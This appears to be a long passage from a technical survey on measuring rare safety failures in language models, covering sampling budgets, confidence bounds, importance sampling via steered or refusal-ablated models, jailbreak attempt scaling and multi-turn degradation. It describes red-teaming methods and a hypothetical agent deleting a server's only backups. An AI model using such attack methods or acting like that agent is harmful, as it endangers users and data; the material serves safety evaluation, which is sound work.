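Some methods pay much more for the freedom to stop at any time. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proposed a test that decides whether a system should answer a given question at all, based on how often its answers are false. After n runs, the test allows for an error in the observed rate of up to

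√( ln(2 · log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the acceptable chance of a mistake. With δ at 5%, it takes about 1,220 clean runs to show that a rate is below 5%. The margin is so wide because it ignores how little the labels vary when failures are rare. With the same margin on the other side, about 13 runs are enough to reject a prompt that fails half the time.

Mohandas also lets the test return "undecided" when the budget runs out. That suits red-team evaluations, because a tester who must label every prompt safe or unsafe will be guessing about prompts near the threshold.

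Other rules stop sampling when the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that ends sampling once the range of plausible values is narrower than a chosen width. It applies this rule to single prompts and to the average for a whole task. In nine trials, each with about 2,000 planned runs, it would have cut between 57% and 97% of the runs. The final scores changed by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

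These savings apply to estimating an average. A precision rule wastes runs when the goal is to classify prompts. A prompt that fails half the time would need about 1,900 runs to narrow its 97% range to five percentage points, but a handful are enough to show that its failure rate is above a 5% threshold. The rule can also stop too early when failures are rare, because a string of identical results quickly makes the range look narrow. Pilditch therefore has optstop treat the range as five times wider when the estimated rate is below 1%. The nine trials didn't test this safeguard because their lowest rate was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately.

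No stopping rule can correct a judge that is consistently wrong. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had language models screen 161 chatbot responses for self-harm risk, querying the models about each response until one label was clearly ahead. The share of safe responses flagged by mistake fell from 15.9% with a single query to 9.5%, a difference of only about three responses. The share of unsafe responses missed stayed at 28%, even though the method used 80 to 90 queries per response. Karnam and Joshi attribute the missed cases partly to errors in the human labels.

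### Comparing two models

Comparisons between models can be misleading if the tester samples them differently. Suppose two identical models both fail on 12.8% of runs of the invented set. If the tester divides one model's runs evenly and the other's by Neyman allocation, then pools the labels, the second model will appear to fail more than twice as often. Averaging by prompt removes this error, but other differences can remain because an adaptive rule may assign some prompts many runs on one model and few on the other.

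Kher and colleagues propose a joint rule. For each prompt, it adds up the expected reduction in uncertainty for both models, picks the prompt with the highest total, and runs it on both, so the models always get the same number of runs as each other on any given prompt.

They tested the joint rule in a simulation with 50 prompts and a pass threshold of 90%. Both models nearly always failed 34 of the prompts and nearly always passed six. On the other ten, one model passed 99% of the time and the other 60%. The table gives the share of simulations in which each method picked the better model:

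| Runs per model | Uniform | Joint rule | Separate greedy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 73.5% | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| 50 | 93.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

Applying the greedy rule to each model separately was the most accurate method, but with the smaller budget the two models got the same runs in only 6% of simulations. The joint rule is somewhat less accurate, but it gives both models the same test. The simulation also suits adaptive methods, because most prompts are easy to classify and the ten that matter differ widely between the models. With two mostly safe models and a failure threshold of 5%, both rules would have the same difficulty as on JailbreakBench.

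## Rare failures behind prompts that look stable

The most serious objection to giving unstable prompts more samples is that the tester will overlook most prompts that fail very rarely. If a prompt fails once in 1,000 runs, ten runs will all pass 99% of the time. Out of 100 such prompts, only about one would show a failure, and a tester who used the remaining samples only on prompts with mixed results would never go back to the other 99.

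Prompts that look safe in one run but occasionally produce harmful responses are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* ran 313 harmful requests once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B. Some of these may be harmless responses that the judge labeled harmful, since such errors add up over 10,000 runs. But if these errors were equally common for all models, they could explain at most Olmo's 17.9%, and the share for Llama 3.1 8B was 74%.

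This objection matters little when estimating the average failure rate, because recording 0 instead of 0.001 for one prompt barely changes the estimate. It matters more when forecasting deployment, because heavy use can turn a tiny failure rate into many failures, and when classifying prompts against a very low threshold. It also matters when searching for a failure, if the tester wants one that is rare and serious.

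### What a clean record can rule out

The 95% upper limit on p after n clean runs is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1−p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1−p)^n is close to e^(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n, known as the rule of three. This approximation is slightly too high for small n. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports exact limits of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.4% after 54, where the rule gives 15% and 5.6%.

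| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that a prompt fails less than once in 1,000 runs, and about 3 million to show that it fails less than once in a million. At 1.7 cents per response, the earlier estimate for Claude Fable 5.2, testing a single prompt would cost about $50 in the first case and $50,000 in the second.

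Passing every run is much stronger evidence about the average failure rate across prompts than about any one prompt's rate. If 1,000 prompts each pass ten runs, the 10,000 runs put their average failure rate below about 0.03%, but a particular prompt could still fail up to 26% of the time.

The number of failures in public use also depends on traffic. A prompt that fails half the time causes 50 failures a day if users send it 100 times a day, while one that fails once in 1,000 runs causes 1,000 if users send it a million times a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day.

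Auditors who need to see a problem several times before they recognise it face a higher limit than 3/n. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that auditors are certain to notice a new type of misbehaviour once it appears ten times in their sample. To be 95% confident that one type will appear at least ten times, auditors need a sample in which it is expected to appear about 16 times. For the same confidence about ten types at once, each must be expected to appear about 20 times. With ten types, an audit of 100,000 responses would therefore reliably catch only those that occur at least once in 5,000 responses.

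A reported failure rate of 0% therefore means little without the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that AI companies also count different things. One Anthropic result counts tasks with 30 attempts each, while a Gemini report counts challenges with 5 to 30 attempts each, so zero successes on ten challenges could mean 50 to 300 attempts.

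### Time to the first unsafe response

A tester can estimate, instead of p, the number of runs a prompt will take to produce its first unsafe response. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) calls this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T. If runs are independent, T averages 1/p. A prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run has an average T of 1,000 and a 90% chance of passing its first 105 runs.

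Many prompts, however, never fail within the budget. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study how long patients live after a treatment, because some patients leave the study and others are still alive when it ends. Survival analysis treats these cases as censored, meaning that the true time is at least as long as the observed one. After 100 runs without a failure, a tester knows only that T is above 100. Recording T as 100 or dropping the prompt would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

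Davidov and colleagues predict a lower bound on T from a prompt's text, aiming for a bound that holds for a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%. They first run a set of training prompts many times and train a model to predict how many runs give a prompt a chance τ of failing at least once. With τ at 10%, the right prediction for a prompt that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would be about 105 runs.

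These predictions may be wrong, so the researchers calibrate them on a separate set of prompts. For each τ, they estimate the share of prompts that fail before their predicted run, then choose the largest τ that keeps this share at or below 10%. A tester can then get the bound for a new prompt from its text alone.

The calibration needs its own sampling budget, which the tester divides among the prompts before seeing any responses. To check a prediction of 200 runs, the tester must be prepared to run the prompt 200 times, so a limit of 150 would waste the samples. The method therefore gives each prompt either a limit equal to its predicted value, f, or no runs. It selects each prompt at random with probability π and weights each selected prompt by 1/π to account for those left out.

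Large weights make the estimate erratic, so the method uses the selection probabilities π that minimise the average of 1/π within the budget. This makes π proportional to 1/√f, except where it reaches 1, and the expected number of runs proportional to √f. Suppose the predicted values of f for two prompts are 100 and 400. The method selects the second prompt half as often but allows it four times as many runs when selected, so its expected allowance is twice as large. The prompt that looks safer therefore gets more of the budget, whereas following flips would give it less.

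### Why responses must not set this budget

The guarantee holds only if the limit on runs is unrelated to T among prompts with the same text. A tester may stop at the first failure, because stopping doesn't change the limit, but changing the limit in response to the labels breaks the guarantee.

Suppose many prompts each fail on 1% of runs, and a tester wants to know what share of them fail at least once in 50 runs. The true share is 39.5%. The tester runs every prompt five times and continues to 100 runs only if the first five include a failure. Every prompt that reaches 50 runs has therefore already failed, so the share measured among those prompts is 100%. Reweighting can't correct this, because a prompt with five clean runs had no chance of reaching 50.

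The guarantee can cover an attacker who changes a request after each refusal, because repeated responses don't have to be independent. But it requires calibration prompts to be drawn at random from the same population as future prompts.

### How well the bounds worked

Davidov and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 simulated prompts, most of them with high failure rates. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget. With small budgets, the bounds from a simpler method that set limits without using the prompts held for well under 90%.

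The next experiment used 99,442 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring toxic language. Llama 3.2 1B completed the sentences, and a classifier labelled the completions. The bounds again held for close to 90% of prompts, with little variation over five repetitions. They became higher and more useful as the budget grew. The uncalibrated predictions were too conservative.

The budget in these comparisons excludes the responses used for training, which made up most of the sampling. Training took 500 responses to each of about 49,700 prompts, or nearly 25 million of the roughly 30 million responses in the experiment. The method also capped its predictions below 2,400 runs, so the results don't show whether it could handle one-in-a-million failures. The experiment tested a very small model on completing sentences, which is very different from refusing harmful requests.

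The 90% figure applies to all prompts together, so a tester can't list the prompts with the highest bounds as safe and expect 90% of those bounds to hold.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling can measure failure rates that direct sampling would take far too long to detect. The tester alters the model so that failures become common, samples from the altered version, and gives each failing response x a weight of P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the original model's probability of producing x and Q(x) is the altered model's. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of sampled responses estimates the original model's failure rate.

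Suppose a prompt fails once in 10,000 runs on the original model and half the time on the altered one. A failure then has an average weight of 1/5,000. One hundred responses from the altered model would include about 50 failures, which gives an estimate of (50 × 1/5,000) / 100, or 1 in 10,000. If all the weights were equal, the standard error would be a tenth of the estimate. Sampling the original model directly would take about a million runs to reach the same precision.

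*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* steers the model using the average difference between its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples. The researchers add a multiple of this difference to the activations as the model generates a response. To keep the steered model close to the original, they can blend the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The method matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and about 500 responses were enough to estimate a failure rate near 1 in 10,000.

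The estimate goes wrong if the altered model misses some of the ways the original fails. Suppose half of a model's failures are plain instructions and half are instructions inside a story, but the altered model never writes stories. The estimate will be half the true rate, and you can't detect the gap from the weights. If the altered model writes stories very rarely, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

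Yang, Mittal and colleagues try to limit this problem by retraining the model in small steps (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). Each step makes the target event more likely but penalises departures from the original model, and the penalty grows when a few responses carry most of the weight. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities down to one in a billion, mostly the appearance of a particular token in a short text. They chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities by other means.

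For the rarest of these events, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting training computation. Individual estimates could still be far off. With 128 responses per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for a typical event with a probability below one in 10 million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Harmful advice can take many more forms than a single token, so it may be much harder to cover. Yang and colleagues also tried repeatedly modifying existing texts, the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), but it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

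Widening the definition of failure after sampling causes a similar error. Liu and colleagues set up two importance-sampling methods for one definition of a toxic story, then reused the samples for broader definitions. Under the broadest, both estimates were about 60% too low. Their own method avoids this by sampling from the original model and moving the budget between partly written responses. But its best gain over direct sampling was about twofold, on an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000.

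### Estimating a failure that never appears

Some failures may be so hard to produce that even altering the model or running a targeted search won't reveal one. The Alignment Research Center has looked for ways to estimate the probability of such failures from the model's internal activations. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the probability that a random input makes a small model choose a particular next token at temperature 0. Only the input is random, so this is closer to forecasting over many prompts than to rerunning one prompt.

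The experiment in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight types of input, such as random English words. For each type, the researchers chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 passes through the model, so direct sampling would almost never have produced the target.

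Their main extrapolation method splits the model's final activations for each input into two parts, one lying along a direction that favours the target token. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. Using 65,000 inputs produces over 4 billion artificial cases, and the estimate is the share of these in which the target token scores highest.

Importance sampling over inputs did better than extrapolation, and both beat direct sampling. ARC still sees a use for extrapolation when inputs that produce the rare output are too hard to find. For example, if a model's output were a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random would give the right probability for that output.

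*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. ARC's scoring had hidden this because it used the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have, to adjust the estimates. The extrapolation method tended to overestimate because the two parts of the activations are not really independent.

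Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than ARC's extrapolation on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted far more, ARC's method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A tester who fears missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer ARC's method even though it is less accurate.

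None of this work comes close to estimating whether a large chatbot will give dangerous advice. ARC's later project, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, beat random sampling with estimates worked out from a network's structure, but only for wide networks with random weights.

### Forecasting the riskiest of many prompts

A tester can also use the riskiest prompts in a small set to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate a failure rate for every prompt in the small set and keep the ten highest. They convert each rate p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line:

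ln(share of prompts with a score of at least ψ) = aψ + b

They then extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest failure rate among n prompts. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of that rate by the same factor. For example, if the top 1 in 100 prompts fails at a rate of 10^−4 and the top 1 in 1,000 at 10^−3, the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase. The forecast is then 10^−2.25 for 1 in 10,000 and 10^−1.69, or about 2%, for 1 in 100,000.

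Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% when the curve was fitted to all the prompts instead of the top ten.

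These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a tester can calculate in a single pass. In a smaller test with real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test set. They can also change considerably if the ten top-ranked prompts are different.

Because only the ten highest failure rates count, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping sampling early on prompts that are unlikely to have one of them. This is a form of adaptive allocation, but it favours prompts with high failure rates over prompts whose responses flip.

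### How many attempts an attacker needs

Feng and colleagues' fitted beta distribution, which predicts how many requests will fail at least once in many attempts, can also give the number of attempts an attacker needs. If a share S of requests survives n attempts, the number needed to reduce the survivors to a smaller share s is about

n · (S/s)^(1/α)

In the earlier example, 20% of requests survived 100 attempts and α was 0.4. Reducing the survivors to 5% would take about 3,200 attempts. Feng and colleagues tested the formula on three combinations of attack, model and judge. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted that 95% of requests would fail within 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions are good, but none extrapolated far beyond the 200 attempts in the data.

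More attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. On GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the letters of a request had a lower success rate on the first try than text from a model trained to write attacks, but a higher one by the 15th.

The fitted curve should be less affected than Davidov and colleagues' bounds by a budget that depends on the labels. The probability of a prompt's labels, given its failure rate, doesn't depend on why the tester stopped, so the fit remains valid if the failure rates follow a beta distribution. But the forecast depends mainly on how many prompts have failure rates near zero, and a tester who adds samples where labels flip collects the least data on those prompts. Feng and colleagues tested uneven budgets only by varying the number of runs per prompt at random, and the errors were larger than when every prompt had the same number of runs.

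### Signals that appear before a flip

A tester could still measure instability more finely than pass-or-fail labels allow. With an open model, the tester can read the probability of every possible next token, so one forward pass shows how likely the response is to open with "Sure" instead of "I can't". Of two prompts that both pass ten runs, one might have a 1 in 100 chance of a compliant opening and the other a 1 in a million chance. The tester could then give the extra samples to the first prompt before any of its runs has failed.

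Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, provide the most direct evidence that a finer measure can find hidden failures. They started with HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100, and tried to predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 runs. They used a second version of the model from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusal. At each step of writing, they blended the two models' scores for the next token:

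α · (original score) + (1−α) · (less safe score)

Pernice and Aranguri measured how often the blended model complied at several values of α, then extended the trend to α = 1, the original model. They found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α increases. If the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the predicted rate for the original model is 1 in 100,000. The method separated the two groups of requests as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. However, they tested only one model and warn that the straight line may not hold elsewhere.

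Adaptive testing can therefore find hidden failures, but the tester needs the model's weights, or at least its token probabilities. The probability of an opening can also mislead, because a model may start politely and then refuse, or comply in words the tester didn't check. Some failures may also give no early signal, just as KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed high in games it was about to lose.

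A tester who only wants to find a failure can make the responses more varied. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, drew 64 responses per prompt from Qwen 2.5 7B and found failures on more prompts as they raised the temperature. Their own method, which drops repetitive or unpromising responses early, found about as many failures as large-scale sampling with 8% to 29% of the computation. Neither approach measures how often the model would fail in normal use.

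### Searching categories of prompts

Prompts that each fail rarely may share a feature that makes failures more likely. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for such features by testing categories of ordinary requests. Each category is a short description of a type of request, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. One model proposes categories and another writes realistic requests that fit them. The target model answers, and a separate model scores how badly each answer breaks a rule such as "The assistant should not be racist". A filter lowers the score if the request openly asked for bad behaviour.

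They tried two ways of choosing the next category. One trains the category model to propose descriptions that lead to higher scores. The other keeps a pool of the worst (highest-scoring) cases so far, asks a language model what they have in common, and tests new requests that share some or all of those features. Across seven models and 12 rules, both methods found higher-scoring categories than random search did with the same number of requests. The second method usually improved faster, especially when few requests were allowed.

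The search found combinations of topic, language and format that a fixed prompt set would probably miss. One model was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when it was asked about future technology in Chinese and told to answer with a numbered list.

Searching by category helps because the tester can combine weak evidence from similar prompts. If 200 similar prompts each fail once in 1,000 runs, ten runs of each have an 86% chance of showing at least one failure, and the tester can then look at what the failing prompts have in common. This search also uses responses to decide where to sample next, but it samples more where scores for bad behaviour are high, not where runs disagree. As with the apparent worst prompt in a set, the tester should score the chosen categories again on new requests.

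### Weighing severity

A rare but severe failure can matter more than a frequent mild one. Suppose a model reproduces song lyrics half the time and gives useful help with a weapon once in 1,000 runs, and an evaluator judges the weapon help 1,000 times as harmful. If both requests are equally common, the weapon request causes twice as much expected harm.

To estimate the average harm, the tester would multiply the Neyman formula by severity, s, as well as by the share of real requests, w. The best number of runs is then proportional to

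w · s · √(p(1−p))

This gives the weapon request about 63 times as many runs as the song request, although its label almost never changes. But the tester can't learn from a five-run trial that the weapon request needs more runs, because all five runs will pass in 99.5% of such trials. The tester therefore needs to set a minimum number of runs for grave requests based on their content, before seeing any responses. The tester also has to judge how many leaked songs are as bad as one piece of weapons advice, since sampling can't settle that.

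Severity also affects how much evidence a developer needs before releasing a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if releasing an unsafe model is L times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to L.

With L at 100 and even odds before testing, the paper's requirement is 915 clean samples for a failure rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. These numbers are consistent with comparing an unsafe model that fails at the stated rate to an acceptable one that fails half as often. If an acceptable model never failed, about half as many samples would be enough. The requirement grows much more slowly with severity than with rarity. Raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of samples, while making the failure 100 times as rare multiplies it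 by about 100.

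## Following a response or conversation further

A tester can continue a response or conversation instead of running the prompt again, as quiescence search continues a line of moves. The tester can let the response run longer, send the model another message or give an agent more steps.

### Limits on length act as horizons

Every evaluation limits the number of tokens, turns or agent steps, and the judge scores whatever the transcript contains when it reaches the limit. The limit is a horizon, and it can make the score too high or too low.

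Suppose an agent has 20 steps to free up space on a company's server. It lists the files and writes a script to delete the largest ones, which include the only backups. It would have run the script at step 21, but the evaluation stops at step 20, and the judge passes the agent because it hasn't deleted anything.

In the opposite case, a user asks whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products. The model first writes that many people mix them to get a stronger cleaner, and then reaches its token limit. The judge labels the response dangerous advice, although the next sentence would have warned that the mixture gives off poisonous gas and that nobody should try it.

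More samples of the same length would tend to repeat both errors. A higher limit would fix these two transcripts but would cut off others midway. A fixed limit could also distort training. If a developer penalises failures only in the first ten turns, the model may learn to fail on the eleventh, much as a chess program pushes a loss past its search horizon.

### Branches inside a response

A tester with access to a model's token probabilities can explore many continuations of a response without sampling them at random. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats generation as a tree. The root is the prompt, each branch adds one possible token, and the probability of a partial response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

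The probabilities of all the harmful responses in the tree add up to the prompt's failure rate, p. The tree is far too large to search completely, but the total probability of the harmful responses found so far is a lower bound on p. Suppose a response opens with "Sure" 2% of the time and turns harmful in 30% of those cases. If the search finds all of these harmful responses, it has shown that p is at least 0.6%, whatever happens after the other openings.

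The search repeatedly picks the partial response with the highest value of

(b/length + Σ cos(v, r)) · probability of the partial response

Here r is the model's internal activation at a given layer, and the sum runs over the layers. The vector v points from the average activation for 64 harmless responses towards the average for 64 harmful ones. The cosine is higher when the activation points in the harmful direction, and the b term makes the search more likely to try short openings that do not yet look harmful.

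The algorithm extends the chosen text by each of its 10 or 20 most likely next tokens, and the judge checks every result. If a partial response is already harmful, the algorithm adds its probability to the lower bound and stops extending it. Otherwise, it keeps the text for later. This stage uses half of the budget. With the other half, the algorithm extends each of the most promising texts by repeatedly adding the most likely next token, until the text becomes harmful or reaches 128 tokens. A poor choice of v would waste computation and leave the bound low, but the bound would still be valid.

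Nazeri and colleagues compared this with ordinary sampling and the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for pass-or-fail data. After k failures in n runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which the chance of k or more failures is 2.5%. The upper end is the rate at which the chance of k or fewer is 2.5%. If k is zero, the lower end is zero.

Each method could generate only 1,000 tokens, which for Phi-4 is about 12 sampled responses. Sampling found no failures at all. The table gives the highest lower bound for each request and the upper bound from sampling at the same settings:

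| Request | Model | Lower bound from the tree | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for authorised use | Phi-4 | 3 in 100 trillion | 28% |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 6 in 10 million | 4.9% |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 in 100 million | 9.2% |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.3 in a million | 10% |

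The method is useful for finding failures, because it returns the harmful responses along with their probabilities. In one experiment it found an odd opening that the model rarely produced but that consistently led to harmful text. It is much less useful for classifying prompts, because a lower bound can show that a failure rate is above a threshold but never that the rate is below it, and these bounds are too low to exceed most thresholds. In the second row, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 80,000.

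The bound also depends on the judge. In the first three experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so a refusal that mentioned one would count too. The method assumes that a harmful opening makes the whole response harmful. This is always true with a word list, because later text can't remove a word, but it may not be true with a judge that evaluates meaning, whose verdict on the cleaning advice might change once the warning is included.

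A search can also produce an upper bound on p by adding the probabilities of finished safe responses. If these total 90%, p is at most 10%. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds of this kind on the probability that a model satisfies a rule. It keeps a record of the partial responses it has not explored, so the bounds are valid whenever the search stops. The upper bound on p will usually fall slowly for long responses, because the safe probability is spread over very many slightly different texts.

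### How failure rates change with more turns

Most recent tests find more failures in longer conversations. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models that play companion characters, and the average share of unsafe conversations rose with length:

| Turns | Unsafe conversations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 19.7% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 7 | 28.1% |

Some increase is inevitable, since every extra response is another chance to fail. The conversations may also have differed in more than length. Only 16.4% of the failures began on the first turn, so fewer than 5% of the seven-turn conversations failed on that turn, about half the rate for one-turn conversations. The longer conversations seem to have opened more mildly, so a one-turn test would not have been equivalent to stopping them after the first turn.

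*TAF-MED* (2026) gives clearer evidence because it reports a separate rate for each turn, so a rise can't be explained by longer conversations having more chances to produce an unsafe response. In 4,000 conversations, users said they intended to treat themselves for a medical problem and then asked follow-up questions. The share of responses with unsafe guidance rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. Among conversations that were safe on the first turn, 61.4% later became unsafe.

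Among conversations with a safe first turn, the share that later became unsafe ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for another model. That other model had a smaller share of unsafe responses on the first turn than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), so the model that does better on the first turn isn't always the one that stays safe.

Other studies also found that responses became less safe as conversations grew longer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) explored every branch of short conversations with three open models and sampled longer ones, in which the share of safe responses fell as low as 15%. *SafeMT* (2025) reported more harmful responses in longer dialogues with models that handle images. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) concluded that random sampling does not explain the difference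 between single-turn and multi-turn results.

But more turns do not always make a test harder. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 55 percentage points more often than single-turn attacks on Gemini 3 Pro but 35 points less often on Nova Lite. Settings also had a large effect. Turning on reasoning lowered the multi-turn success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast by about 45 points.

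Repeated attempts can raise the failure rate even if the model sees none of the earlier ones. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, an automated attacker saw the model's earlier responses, but the model received each message as a new conversation. The attacker succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases in the first round and in 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds. Because the model had no history, the increase came from the attacker's extra attempts and what it learned from earlier responses.

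Further attempts may also bring diminishing returns. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one automated attacker got 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 at the first step, and the number of new successes had fallen sharply by the third.

A comparison between attacks or models therefore needs the same limits throughout. *MT-JailBench* (2026) treats turns, retries and restarts as parts of one search budget. Its restricted test allows three retries per turn, ten interactions in total and no restarts. Forecasting failures in public use also requires data on how long real conversations are. If 80% of companion chats lasted one turn and 20% lasted seven, the rates in *CompanionSafe* would imply failures in about 13% of conversations, less than half the seven-turn figure.

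### Choosing which conversations to continue

Long conversations use more of the sampling budget, so a tester may want to stop some of them early. A conversation that was safe when the tester stopped it is censored, like a prompt that never failed within its budget. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) handles this with the Kaplan-Meier method from medical research, which estimates the share of conversations still safe after t turns as

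(1 − d₁/n₁) · (1 − d₂/n₂) · … · (1 − d_t/n_t)

where n_i is the number of conversations that were still safe and running before turn i, and d_i is the number that failed on that turn. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail on the first turn. The tester stops 50 of the others, continues 40 and sees 4 more failures. The estimated share still safe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the failure rate is 19%. Counting 14 failures in 100 conversations would give only 14%.

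*MUSE* (2026) warns that the average number of turns before a failure can mislead if it covers only the conversations that failed. A model that fails in 2 of 200 conversations, both times on turn 3, has a lower average than one that fails in 150 of 200, always on turn 6, but it is much safer.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that the tester didn't choose which conversations to stop based on how risky they looked. A tester following the chess rule would violate this assumption by continuing conversations in which the model seemed to waver and stopping the rest. This is acceptable if every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of continuing and the tester weights the results accordingly.

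Suppose 1,000 conversations are safe after five turns, and a judge flags 100 of them because the model has started to give in. The tester continues all 100, and 30 fail by turn ten. The tester also continues a random 90 of the other 900, and two fail. Each of those two represents ten conversations, so the estimate is 30 + 20 = 50 failures, or 5%. Following only the flagged conversations would have given an estimate of 3%, and dividing the 32 observed failures by the 190 continued conversations would have given 17%.

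Even here, the tester put too much of the budget into the flagged group for estimating the average. Neyman allocation would continue about 50 of the flagged conversations and 140 of the others, making a flagged conversation about three times as likely to be continued as another, instead of ten times. To find a failure, the tester should continue all the flagged conversations first.

*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents DAPRO, a method that allocates a budget dynamically across multi-turn conversations. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents a related method, PROBE, for agent tasks that arrive one after another. PROBE predicts an upper bound on the number of steps each task will take. The bound is meant to hold for a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%.

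The user may stop an agent before it finishes, so nobody knows whether the bound was right. The organisation can continue the run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. PROBE continues the run to the bound with probability π and otherwise doesn't continue it at all, because stopping partway might not show whether the bound held.

PROBE estimates how often its bounds are wrong from the runs it continues, weighting them by 1/π as Davidov and colleagues do. To reduce the noise from large weights, it also uses a model's prediction, ρ, of the chance that the bound is wrong. With π at 0.25 and ρ at 0.1, each task gives one of these signals:

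| What happened | Signal |
|---|---|
| PROBE did not continue the run | 0.1 |
| It continued the run and the bound held | −0.3 |
| It continued the run and the bound was too low | 3.7 |

The average signal equals the true error rate even if ρ is wrong. PROBE raises later bounds when the signal is above the target error rate and lowers them when it is below. It sets π to keep the expected shortfall in coverage small without exceeding the budget, and carries unspent budget over to later tasks.

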